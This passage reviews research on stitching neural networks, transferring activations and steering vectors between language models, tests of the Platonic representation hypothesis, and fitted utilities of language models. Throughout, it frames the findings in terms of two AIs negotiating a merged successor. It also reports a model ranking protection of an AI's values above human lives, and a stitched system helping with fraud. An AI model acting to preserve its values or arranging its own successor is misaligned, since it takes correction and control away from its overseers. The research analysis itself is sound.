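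In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network on plain patches of color and another on grayscale handwritten digits. They stitched the front of the color network to the back of the digit network and trained the map between them on color patches, with each color assigned to one of the ten outputs. The stitched network was 100% accurate wherever they made the join, although the patches contained no digits.

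Smith and colleagues also replaced the front network with synthetic data. They chose a random list of numbers for each category, added noise to make many examples, and fed these through a trained map into an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest joins but at least 96.6% from the third block of layers onward, compared with 76.1% for the intact classifier on real photographs. They conclude that stitching can succeed merely because the front network's activations fall into well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters represent.

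The map can do something that neither network did. Suppose, for example, that A's front half produces roughly (1, 0) for a safe bet and (0, 1) for a risky one, and B's back half outputs "accept" if the first number is larger and "refuse" if the second is. If M leaves the pair unchanged, the stitched network accepts safe bets and refuses risky ones. If M swaps the numbers, the network does the reverse. The two matrices are equally simple, and A and B are the same in both cases. Training produces one matrix or the other depending on the trainer's labels.

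Smith and colleagues did much the same with real networks. They cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined it with a map trained on labels that were off by one, so that an image of a 7 was labeled 8. The map learned the new labels, and it worked best when the join was late in the network. The back half was unchanged, but it now gave different answers for the same images.

The penalty can also be misleadingly high when a good map exists. Balogh and Jelasity think that a failed stitch is still good evidence that two representations differ. Smith and colleagues disagree, because training may have missed a map that would work. Results for large vision models favor Smith and colleagues. Mai and colleagues joined the same two models at layer 2 and raised their result from 25.1% to 51.7% by changing only how they trained the map.

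A single successful stitch shows compatibility in one direction only. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two representations are equivalent for a task only if there is a good map each way. For example, a layer maps its input to its output, but there may be no map back if the layer has discarded information.

Some successful stitches seem to do more than memorize the outputs wanted for one task. Mai and colleagues fitted some of their maps on 1.1 million general images instead of images from the test task. At layer 22, these maps did about as well as task-specific ones on satellite images, and as well or better on animal species. A map that had only memorized one task's outputs should not have transferred like this. However, the final predictions still came from a new classifier trained on each task.

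### Moving activations between language models

Stitching two language models would mean joining their residual streams. A transformer's residual stream is the list of numbers it keeps for each token, which every layer reads from and adds to. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps of the form Mh + c between the residual streams of small and large models, and found that the two represented text in similar ways. They used the maps to move analysis tools from one model to another, which takes less compute than training the tools again.

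Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations while it runs to change its behavior. If v is a steering vector for the small model, adding it to h changes the map's output from Mh + c to Mh + Mv + c, so the corresponding vector for the large model is Mv. They report that transferred steering vectors and transferred probes (simple classifiers that read some property from the activations) could effectively match the performance of the originals. Some kinds of features transferred differently from others.

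This comes closer to transferring a disposition than anything in the image experiments, but it is still far from transferring a goal. A steering vector works only if the receiving model's later layers already respond to that direction. It doesn't change the model's weights, so someone has to keep adding it. And a vector that transfers between a small model and a large one may not transfer between models from rival developers.

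Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried to move a single activation state between models from different developers: Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Google's FLAN-T5-base. For each pair, Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to convert the first model's middle-layer activations for a question into the second model's activations for the same question.

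The first test checked whether the converted activations were closer to the second model's own activations for the same question than to its activations for 19 other questions. None of the 20 questions had been used in training, and guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The success rate was 45% from Qwen2 to Phi-3, 50% from Qwen2 to Mistral, 45% from Phi-3 to Mistral, and 5% from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5. FLAN-T5 has a different kind of architecture. The part that processes its input uses the words on both sides of each word, while the other three models use only the words before it.

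The second test checked whether the converted activations changed what the receiving model wrote. Cárdenas Piepereit gave the model only the prompt "Answer:", replaced one middle-layer activation state with the converted one, and let the model write up to 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the text was closer to the original question than to any of the other 19 questions, measured using the receiving model's own activations. In the control condition, the converted state came from an unrelated question.

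| From → to | Success with the right question's state | Success in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Only the transfer from Qwen2 to Phi-3 had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.047 after correcting for the three comparisons). That result rests on seven successes in 30 trials, which were not fully independent because they used ten questions three times each. The transfers involving Mistral failed even though both pairs had done well on the first test, so a map can produce activations that resemble the receiving model's own without having the same effect on its output. Cárdenas Piepereit lists several possible reasons, including model size and the choice of layer, but doesn't decide between them.

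Even successful transfers conveyed the general subject more than the specific question. After receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle. A question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have. The study didn't test whether preferences, refusal habits or other dispositions transferred between the models.

### Whose dispositions a stitched system would have

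A stitched system should mostly have B's dispositions. This is an inference from how stitching works, since the experiments described above measured accuracy rather than dispositions. If the map always turned A's activations into exactly the ones B would have produced, B's back half would give B's usual response to every input, including every gamble and every request to deceive someone. Mai and colleagues similarly note that a perfect match would leave little room for the two models' strengths to complement each other.

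In practice the match is imperfect, and B receives only the information that A's front half passes on. Suppose B refuses to help with fraud, but A's front half discards the details that distinguish a fraudulent invoice from an honest one. B's tendency to refuse would be intact but would rarely be triggered. The stitched system might then help with fraud even though neither A nor B would have done so alone.

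The position of the join also matters. If both networks have 24 layers, a join after layer 2 uses 22 of B's layers, while a join after layer 22 uses only two. A may already have computed most of the decision by layer 22, and the combined network could then behave more like A. Predicting which network's dispositions it would show requires knowing which layers produce them.

How the map is trained could matter even more. A map fitted to B's own activations, or to B's final activations as in Mai and colleagues' first stage, is trained to match B's behavior. With labels, the trainer can choose any target, and the shifted digits show that this can override what B would have done. If two AIs agreed to build a stitched successor, each would therefore have to check the map as well as the two halves.

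Mai and colleagues also built a system that keeps the back halves of both models. An image goes through one shared set of early layers, then separately through the later layers of CLIP and of DINOv2, and a language model uses both outputs. Sharing the first 14 layers gave 84% of the benefit of running both vision models in full, and added 39% to the computation instead of 100%. Two AIs joined this way might each keep most of their dispositions, but the system, like an ensemble, would still need a rule for resolving disagreements between the back halves.

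## The convergent-representation hypothesis and its re-tests

Stitching often works between networks that started from different weights, and sometimes between networks trained on different data. One explanation is that capable networks learn to represent the world in much the same way, whoever trains them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a strong version of this idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. If it is right, translating between different developers' models should become easier as the models improve. Later studies have re-tested the evidence, and their results depend heavily on how they measured similarity.

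### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training data, training objective and kind of input. It is called Platonic after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the structure of the world that produced them.

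The hypothesis concerns the similarities a network assigns to pairs of inputs, not the activations themselves. If f(x) is the network's list of activations for input x, the similarity of inputs x and y is the inner product f(x)·f(y), the sum of the products of their matching entries. Two networks are aligned if they assign similar values to the same pairs of inputs. Researchers can therefore compare a layer of 768 units with one of 4,096, or a vision model given images with a language model given their captions.

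Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Training on more tasks narrows the options, because fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. And deep networks tend toward simple solutions, which would make a very large network less likely to learn a needlessly complicated representation of its own.

They also give a proof for a simplified world. Take two events that each occur in 1% of short time windows. By chance, they would share a window 0.01% of the time. If they share one 0.5% of the time, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance. The logarithm of that ratio, about 3.9, is their pointwise mutual information. Some training methods teach a network to tell inputs that occur together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the ideal result is a representation in which the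 similarity of two inputs equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant. If every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, the images and the sentences have the same statistics, so a vision model and a language model arrive at the same similarities.

As a small check, Huh and colleagues measured how often colors occur near each other in photographs and how close together language models place the words for colors. Both measures gave roughly the same layout of colors as human perception.

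The proof doesn't cover cases where images and sentences carry different information. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph of an eclipse shows, and no photograph can easily convey a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues also expect narrow systems to be exceptions, since a protein-structure predictor and a lane-following car may have little in common. They add that convergence could instead result from developers using similar hardware and often trying to imitate human reasoning.

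### Two measures of similarity

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two representations as a whole. Let X be a table with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each unit in network A, and let Y be the same for network B. Subtracting each column's average gives X_c and Y_c. The linear version of the score is

CKA = ‖X_cᵀY_c‖² / (‖X_cᵀX_c‖ · ‖Y_cᵀY_c‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying it all by one number leaves the score unchanged, but stretching it more in some directions than in others can lower it.

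Mutual nearest neighbors compares only which inputs lie close together. For each input i, let N_A(i) be the k inputs nearest to it in network A, and N_B(i) the k nearest in network B. The score is the average share of neighbors in common:

mKNN = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The exact distances don't matter, nor does the order of the k neighbors.

The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose each network represents six words by a single number.

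| | cat | dog | car | truck | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbor in both networks, so the mutual nearest-neighbor score with k = 1 is a perfect 1. But the vehicles and the fruit have swapped positions. For one-number representations, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation, and here it is only about 0.25. The two representations match locally, in which words are closest to each other, but not globally, in how the groups are arranged.

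Huh and colleagues relied on nearest neighbors because CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even among models that take the same kind of input. They considered CKA too strict, since two models may not need to agree on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

### The original evidence

Their first test used 78 vision models, 1,000 photographs of scenes and k = 10. Models that did well on more of 19 image-classification tasks had more similar representations than weaker models did. The models included large transformers and dozens of small ResNets, many of them trained on synthetic images, so differences in training data could account for some of the pattern.

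The second test compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues computed the alignment score for every combination of layers and kept the highest. Language models that were better at predicting text were more closely aligned with the vision models. Language models more closely aligned with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. Longer, more detailed captions increased alignment too.

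The highest alignment score was only about 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbors, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with large differences still to explain.

### Translating text embeddings without paired examples

A text embedding model turns a passage into one list of numbers, its embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models may give the same passage completely different lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any text that both models have embedded. They call the idea behind vec2vec the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and limit it to networks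 that share a training objective and kind of input.

Vec2vec converts each model's embeddings into a shared format, then from that format into either model's own. With no paired examples, it has no correct translations to learn from, so its training relies on indirect constraints:

- A second network tries to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec learns to fool it.
- An embedding converted into the shared format and back should return unchanged.
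- An embedding translated into the other model's format and back should also return unchanged.
- Texts should be as similar to each other after translation as they were before.

For one pair of models, dropping either of the last two constraints reduced accuracy from 91% to about zero.

Jha and colleagues trained most of their translators on embeddings of a million passages from each model, with no passage in both sets. To test a translator, they translated an embedding and looked for the closest match among 8,192 real embeddings from the target model. When the two models were built on different pretrained networks, such as BERT and T5, the closest match was the right passage 82% to 100% of the time, compared with about 0% without translation. For some pairs of models, they could use translated embeddings of private emails to learn something about the contents of up to 80% of the emails.

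They also report cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The best value in their main results is 0.92, but it comes from two models that were both built on BERT and whose embeddings already matched perfectly without translation. Cosine similarity can also be high when translation fails. For one pair of models built on different networks, vec2vec reached 0.87 and found the right passage 93% of the time, while an older matching method reached 0.85 but almost never found the right passage.

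Vec2vec was unreliable for models built on different networks. For one such pair, only 3 of 15 training runs succeeded, compared with 14 of 15 for a pair built on the same network, and the main results come from the best of several runs. Accuracy on medical records fell to between 1% and 60% for models built on different networks. Translation to or from CLIP, which learned partly from images, was right between 0% and 72% of the time. Vec2vec also needs a lot of data; in one test, 50,000 embeddings from the source model gave 81% accuracy, but 10,000 gave only 1%. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns embeddings with linear transformations instead.

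These results are good evidence that embedding models share a detailed structure, because vec2vec had no other way to find the right matches. But all of these models were trained to place similar texts close together, so some agreement is unsurprising. An embedding also summarizes a finished text, whereas a running language model has activations at every layer for every token. Translating an embedding conveys what a text is about, but not how a language model would respond to it.

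### How width and depth inflate the scores

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that unrelated networks can get high CKA scores by chance, and that these chance scores rise with network size. Larger models could therefore get higher similarity scores because of their size alone.

The first problem is width. With many units and few inputs, small accidental correlations between units add up. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) give an exact formula for the average score when the inputs are paired at random:

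chance CKA = √(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1)

Here D_A and D_B are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions in which each one's activations vary substantially. For random activations of width d, the effective dimension is about nd/(n + d), so chance CKA is about d/(n + d). Chance neighbor overlap is k/(n − 1), regardless of width.

| Number of inputs | Chance CKA at width 1,024 | Chance neighbor overlap with k = 10 |
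|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

Two unrelated representations can therefore score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs. The original study used 1,024 image-caption pairs, and its representations ranged from about a fifth as many dimensions as inputs to eight times as many. At the top of this range, random activations would score about 0.89. Real activations usually vary in far fewer directions than random ones, so their chance scores are lower but still differ between models.

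The second problem is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs. The best of 768 scores will usually be higher than the best of 50, even if none of the layers are related.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. Any remaining similarity is due to chance. They compute the score for 200 shuffles and set a threshold τ that chance alone would exceed at most 5% of the time. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

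(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0. When a study reports the best score over all pairs of layers, the best score is found again for each shuffle, and the threshold is set from those scores.

They then repeated the original comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that measures distances between nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration, so the models agreed on which inputs were neighbors but not on how far apart they were.

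Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging only on shared local neighborhoods. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation, because models that shared the whole arrangement would also share neighborhoods. In the six-word example, the two networks fit the Aristotelian hypothesis but not the Platonic one.

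### What happens with millions of samples

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) questions whether even the neighborhoods match in any detail. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%. With so few inputs, a car's nearest neighbor may be another car in both a vision model and a language model because there is nothing closer. With millions of inputs, the nearest neighbor might be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, but a caption that mentions the same make of car in the language model.

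They kept k at 10 but searched for neighbors in much larger collections. Overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 on 1,024 samples to 0.008 on 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, but the two models share almost none of their closest neighbors. When they instead set k to 1% of the collection, overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew. The models evidently group inputs into similar broad categories but differ in fine detail. The neighborhoods that survived calibration are also coarse by this standard, because they covered about 1% of the inputs.

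Better language models may not close the gap either. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among newer ones, alignment with vision no longer rose with scores on reasoning and general-knowledge tests. The trend partly continued for two of the original measures, which are closer to plain text prediction. Longer captions increased alignment only up to about 100 to 250 words.

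Their results are more encouraging for combining two language models. Pairs of models that took the same kind of input, such as DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues also compared how six language models ranked the similarity of detailed descriptions of objects in the same category. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even between model families. This fine-grained agreement could reflect overlapping training text as much as any tendency to converge on reality.

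Shi and colleagues interpret the falling scores differently. They argue that enlarging the collection while keeping k fixed brings the ten nearest neighbors much closer to the input, so the score measures similarity at a smaller scale, and that this explains at least part of the fall. When they increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Overlap between pairs of vision models declined more slowly, and overlap between Pythia language models that differed only in their random seeds barely changed.

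The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Both find that overlap stays about the same when k grows with the collection and falls when it doesn't. A vision model and a language model could still count as sharing a representation if agreeing on broad categories is enough, but not if they must also agree on fine distinctions.

### Whether the calibration hides real agreement

Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration shows that global agreement is missing. The threshold for the best pair of layers tends to follow whichever pair has the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the most real similarity. Suppose a small model's best raw CKA is 0.50 and its threshold is 0.20, so its calibrated score is 0.375. A larger model has a best raw score of 0.60, but one of its other layers has a very high effective dimension and raises the threshold to 0.40, so its calibrated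 score is 0.333. The calibrated score falls with size while the raw score rises, even if the chance score for the best-matching layers is the same in both models.

They checked this on four families of language models. The table shows how consistently CKA with vision models rose as the language models got larger, from 1 if it always rose to −1 if it always fell.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
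|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where raw CKA rose faster than the threshold. It disappeared, weakened or reversed in the other three families, where the highest chance score rose at least as fast as raw CKA. When Shi and colleagues used the middle or last layer of each model instead of searching for the best pair, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

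Their explanation has gaps. The trend for LLaMA-1 still reversed when they calibrated each pair of layers separately before choosing the best, although they had expected it to keep its direction. They had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. The larger models in these families were also deeper and wider, so the effects of size, depth and width are hard to separate.

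Huh and colleagues trimmed extreme activations before comparing models, a seemingly minor choice that could matter just as much. With the same trimming, CKA and neighbor overlap at the middle layer both rose with the size of BLOOMZ models, but without it both fell. The local trend that remained after calibration is therefore not completely certain either.

### A rival explanation

The Platonic hypothesis explains alignment by a shared reality. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a more specific explanation, that models learn which attributes belong to which objects and encode each attribute as a direction in their activations. In simplified form,

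f(x) = m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + … + noise

The sum covers only the attributes that x has. Each a is the model's direction for one attribute, and each m is how strongly the model expresses it. The attributes are the same for every model, but the directions, strengths and noise depend on the architecture and training.

This would explain why neighborhoods match across models but distances don't. Cats and dogs are both animals and both live in people's homes. One model might give more weight to "animal" and another to "lives in a home", but in both, a cat would be closer to a dog than to a truck. The distances would depend on the weights.

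Bangachev and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a short list of active features. These features usually matched better across models than the original activations did. Subtracting each model's average activation also increased alignment, as expected if part of the difference between models is a bias specific to each one. Common words were more closely aligned than rare ones, which fits the idea that models have noisier representations of things that appear less often in their training data.

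They also doubt that chance fully explains the effect of width. A wider layer can keep the directions for different attributes closer to perpendicular, which reduces interference between them and could make wider models genuinely more alike. The feature directions they extracted from 30 models did become more nearly perpendicular with width. However, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the models' actual activations, so their calibrated results don't depend on treating activations as random noise.

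Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that even perfect alignment wouldn't prove that models had discovered the structure of reality. They draw on a problem raised by Fodor. Suppose an internal state is usually active for dogs but sometimes for horses in poor light. The correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and is always right. A second model with the same pattern would match the first perfectly, but the question would remain open. They argue that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, and that the alignment results show only that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share a semantic structure but also finds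 the Platonic interpretation unmotivated.

### What each way of combining networks would need

Linear stitching can work even if the full Platonic hypothesis is false. A matrix can stretch some directions more than others, so it can correct differences that lower CKA. Suppose A's activations vary equally along two uncorrelated directions, and B's are the same except that they are ten times larger along one direction. CKA is only about 0.71, but a matrix can convert A's activations into B's exactly.

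Ordinary training can produce differences like this. Shi and colleagues studied a simple linear network that compresses and then reconstructs its input. Separate training runs produced representations that a matrix could convert into each other, apart from sampling noise. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs met a strict CKA standard at any finite sample size. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs met the standard reliably once there was enough data. Two developers' models could therefore score poorly on global similarity because of a training setting and still be easy to stitch.

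The Aristotelian hypothesis, however, does not guarantee that linear stitching will work. In the six-word example, each word has the same nearest neighbor in both networks, but no map of the form Mh + c can turn A's numbers into B's, because the vehicles and the fruit are in a different order in the two networks. A nonlinear map could, but it might also do some of the task itself.

Translating between two models' representations without paired examples requires the strong hypothesis behind vec2vec, because the structure of the representations has to be distinctive enough to identify the right matches. Developers who agreed to combine their models wouldn't need that hypothesis, because they could run the same texts through both models and fit a translation map to the resulting pairs.

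None of these hypotheses, even if true, would guarantee that averaging weights works. The two small networks whose average always outputs 0 have a CKA of exactly 1, because swapping the hidden units doesn't change the similarity of any two inputs. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that the units of networks with the same architecture can often be reordered to match.

Distillation and ensembles use only the models' outputs, so they don't depend on any version of the hypothesis. If the Platonic hypothesis is true, though, a capable student might come to represent the world much as its teachers do without anyone planning it.

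Transplanting the part of a network that encodes its values, as Dai suggested, would probably require the most detailed agreement between the two models' representations. Suppose model A's goal depends on whether a person has consented to something. If model B barely distinguishes consent from coercion, the transplanted part would not work properly in B, however well the two models agree about animals and vehicles. The tests so far have mostly used photographs, captions and short texts, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that convergence in how models represent the effects of actions is largely unexplored. Two models could also represent a choice identically and still choose differently, as with the safe and risky bets in the stitching example.

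## Whether models that encode alike also reason and choose alike

Tests of the Platonic hypothesis mostly compare models' activations, not how each model uses them. To build a joint successor, two AIs would have to reconcile their behavior and their preferences, both of which similar activations might predict poorly.

### Similar inputs, different processing

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems to 16 language models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The problems came in equal numbers from tests of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. For each problem, they recorded every layer's activations at the last input token and whether the model answered correctly. Most of their results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

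To separate taking in a problem from answering it, they trained a probe to predict from a layer's activations whether the model would get the problem right. They define the "post-decision stage" as starting at the first layer where the probe beat chance.

| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before the decision stage | 0.875 |
| Layers after it | 0.274 |
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
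| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Untrained networks | 0.864 |
| Trained networks | 0.612 |

They conclude that language models share a way of taking in text but not a way of reasoning about it.

The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed. The Platonic hypothesis suggests the opposite, since models that solve a problem should have a better grasp of reality. Usama and Chang propose that attention spreads more evenly over the words of a hard problem, so every model ends up with similar, unspecific information. In the six models they checked, attention tended to be more diffuse on harder problems, but this is only a correlation.

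They then looked for a signal of correctness shared across models. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model's answer was right. But removing that signal from a model's activations changed only 1.5% of its answers on problems that every model had solved, and 5.5% on problems that at least ten had solved. The signal seems to be shared across models but to have little effect on their answers.

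### Weaknesses in the design

The probe's 66% accuracy is only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome, which would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing such a weak signal might change few answers even if the models relied heavily on information about correctness that the probe missed. The 1.5% figure is also based on very few problems, because all 14 models solved only five of the 800.

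The boundary between the two stages depends on a probe of the same kind. If a probe barely beats chance even in its best layer, luck can influence which layer it first does so in. Elsewhere, Usama and Chang report an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision stage.

"Post-decision" also refers to later layers, not to later steps of reasoning. All the activations come from the last input token, before the model has written anything. A model that solves a word problem in several written steps does much of its reasoning after that point. The last layers also prepare the next token, so some of the divergence may come from differences between the families' tokenizer vocabularies.

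The untrained networks are a useful check on the high scores because their random weights contain no information about reality. Pairs of them still scored 0.864, almost as high as the trained models before the decision stage. Their nearest neighbors also overlapped more than those of trained networks (0.592 against 0.435). Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design, and that training makes models less alike.

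Raw CKA is biased upward when there are few inputs, but this bias probably doesn't explain the difference between hard and easy problems. Random activations 2,048 units wide would score about 0.91 on the 201 hard problems and 0.90 on the 224 easy ones, a difference of 0.01, whereas the measured difference was 0.067. Neighbor overlap and a comparison of the two largest models both showed a difference in the same direction.

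The pattern was clear for science and misconceptions, but negligible for everyday situations and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result, and say it needs independent testing.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares how well three model families, Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4, retrieve facts buried in filler. The families were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer but differ in how they access earlier text. Across 74 pairs of models from different families, pairs with more similar representations tended to have larger gaps in retrieval ability (a correlation of 0.48, or 0.30 after controlling for model size). Two models can therefore encode short texts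 alike while one lacks an ability the other has.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

To measure preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. The models had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because some models always pick the same letter when they have no preference.

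They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of outcome x varies from one choice to the next around an average μ_x, with a spread of σ_x. The chance that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the chance is 50%. If μ_x is higher by 1 and both spreads are 1, it is about 76%. Preferences count as coherent if one set of these numbers predicts most of the choices, including choices left out of the fitting.

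Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also predicted the utilities from the models' activations, with greater accuracy in larger models.

The most important result for mergers is what the researchers call utility convergence. They listed each model's 500 utilities and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of lists. The similarity rose substantially with scale, across model families, which suggests that larger models have increasingly similar preferences.

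High similarity over a broad list can hide a serious conflict. Suppose two models assign these utilities:

| | Asteroid strike | Less poverty | Free kayak | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Model B | −10 | 8 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Their cosine similarity is 0.91, but they take opposite sides on both policies, the only outcomes they would need to negotiate over.

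Many of the outcomes also begin with "You receive" or "You become". Two models that give the same high score to "You receive $500,000" have identical utilities for that item, but each score refers to a different model receiving the money. This kind of agreement would make a merger harder to negotiate.

### How stable the utilities are

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version barely changed when they translated the questions, added typos, relabeled the options or put the questions after unrelated programming text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead varied the task, having five models make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all.

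The broad ranking of 50 outcomes held up, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate (how much of one is worth as much as the other) differed by a factor of 2.47 between contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for no region when it had no task. Two AIs negotiating over a successor would get different terms depending on the context in which someone measured their preferences.

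The answer format also affects which preferences a model appears to have. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) added a "no preference" option to the country comparisons, GPT-4o chose it every time. The model may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer, so this doesn't prove that it is impartial. But the original forced choice may have made a very slight leaning look like a large difference in value.

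In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test of coherence. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed.

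The models picked the better version 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly. The coherence test is strict because a single small dip fails a whole sequence, and most sequences showed a clear upward trend. Coherence didn't rise steadily with model size. With reasoning turned off, the small, medium and standard GPT-5.4 models passed 25%, 54% and 41% of the time. Reasoning raised these figures to 58%, 74% and 59%.

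### Whether the utilities act as goals

A goal should affect what a system does, as well as which option it names. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the original finding of coherence replicated well by this measure.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had earlier ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the favored outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

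The models could have done better work, since telling them that good performance was important produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. They also did worse work when success would fund something plainly harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring the promised consequences.

However, a model's utilities evidently predict some of its choices and recommendations. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite research in which measured preferences predicted donation advice and refusals. But the utilities are weak evidence of a goal that a model would work toward across different tasks.

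A model may not even have a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found more cycles in the choices of seven models than random noise around one ranking could produce. They argue that a model may contain several consistent rankings and draw on a different one each time. Suppose it uses these three equally often:

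- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

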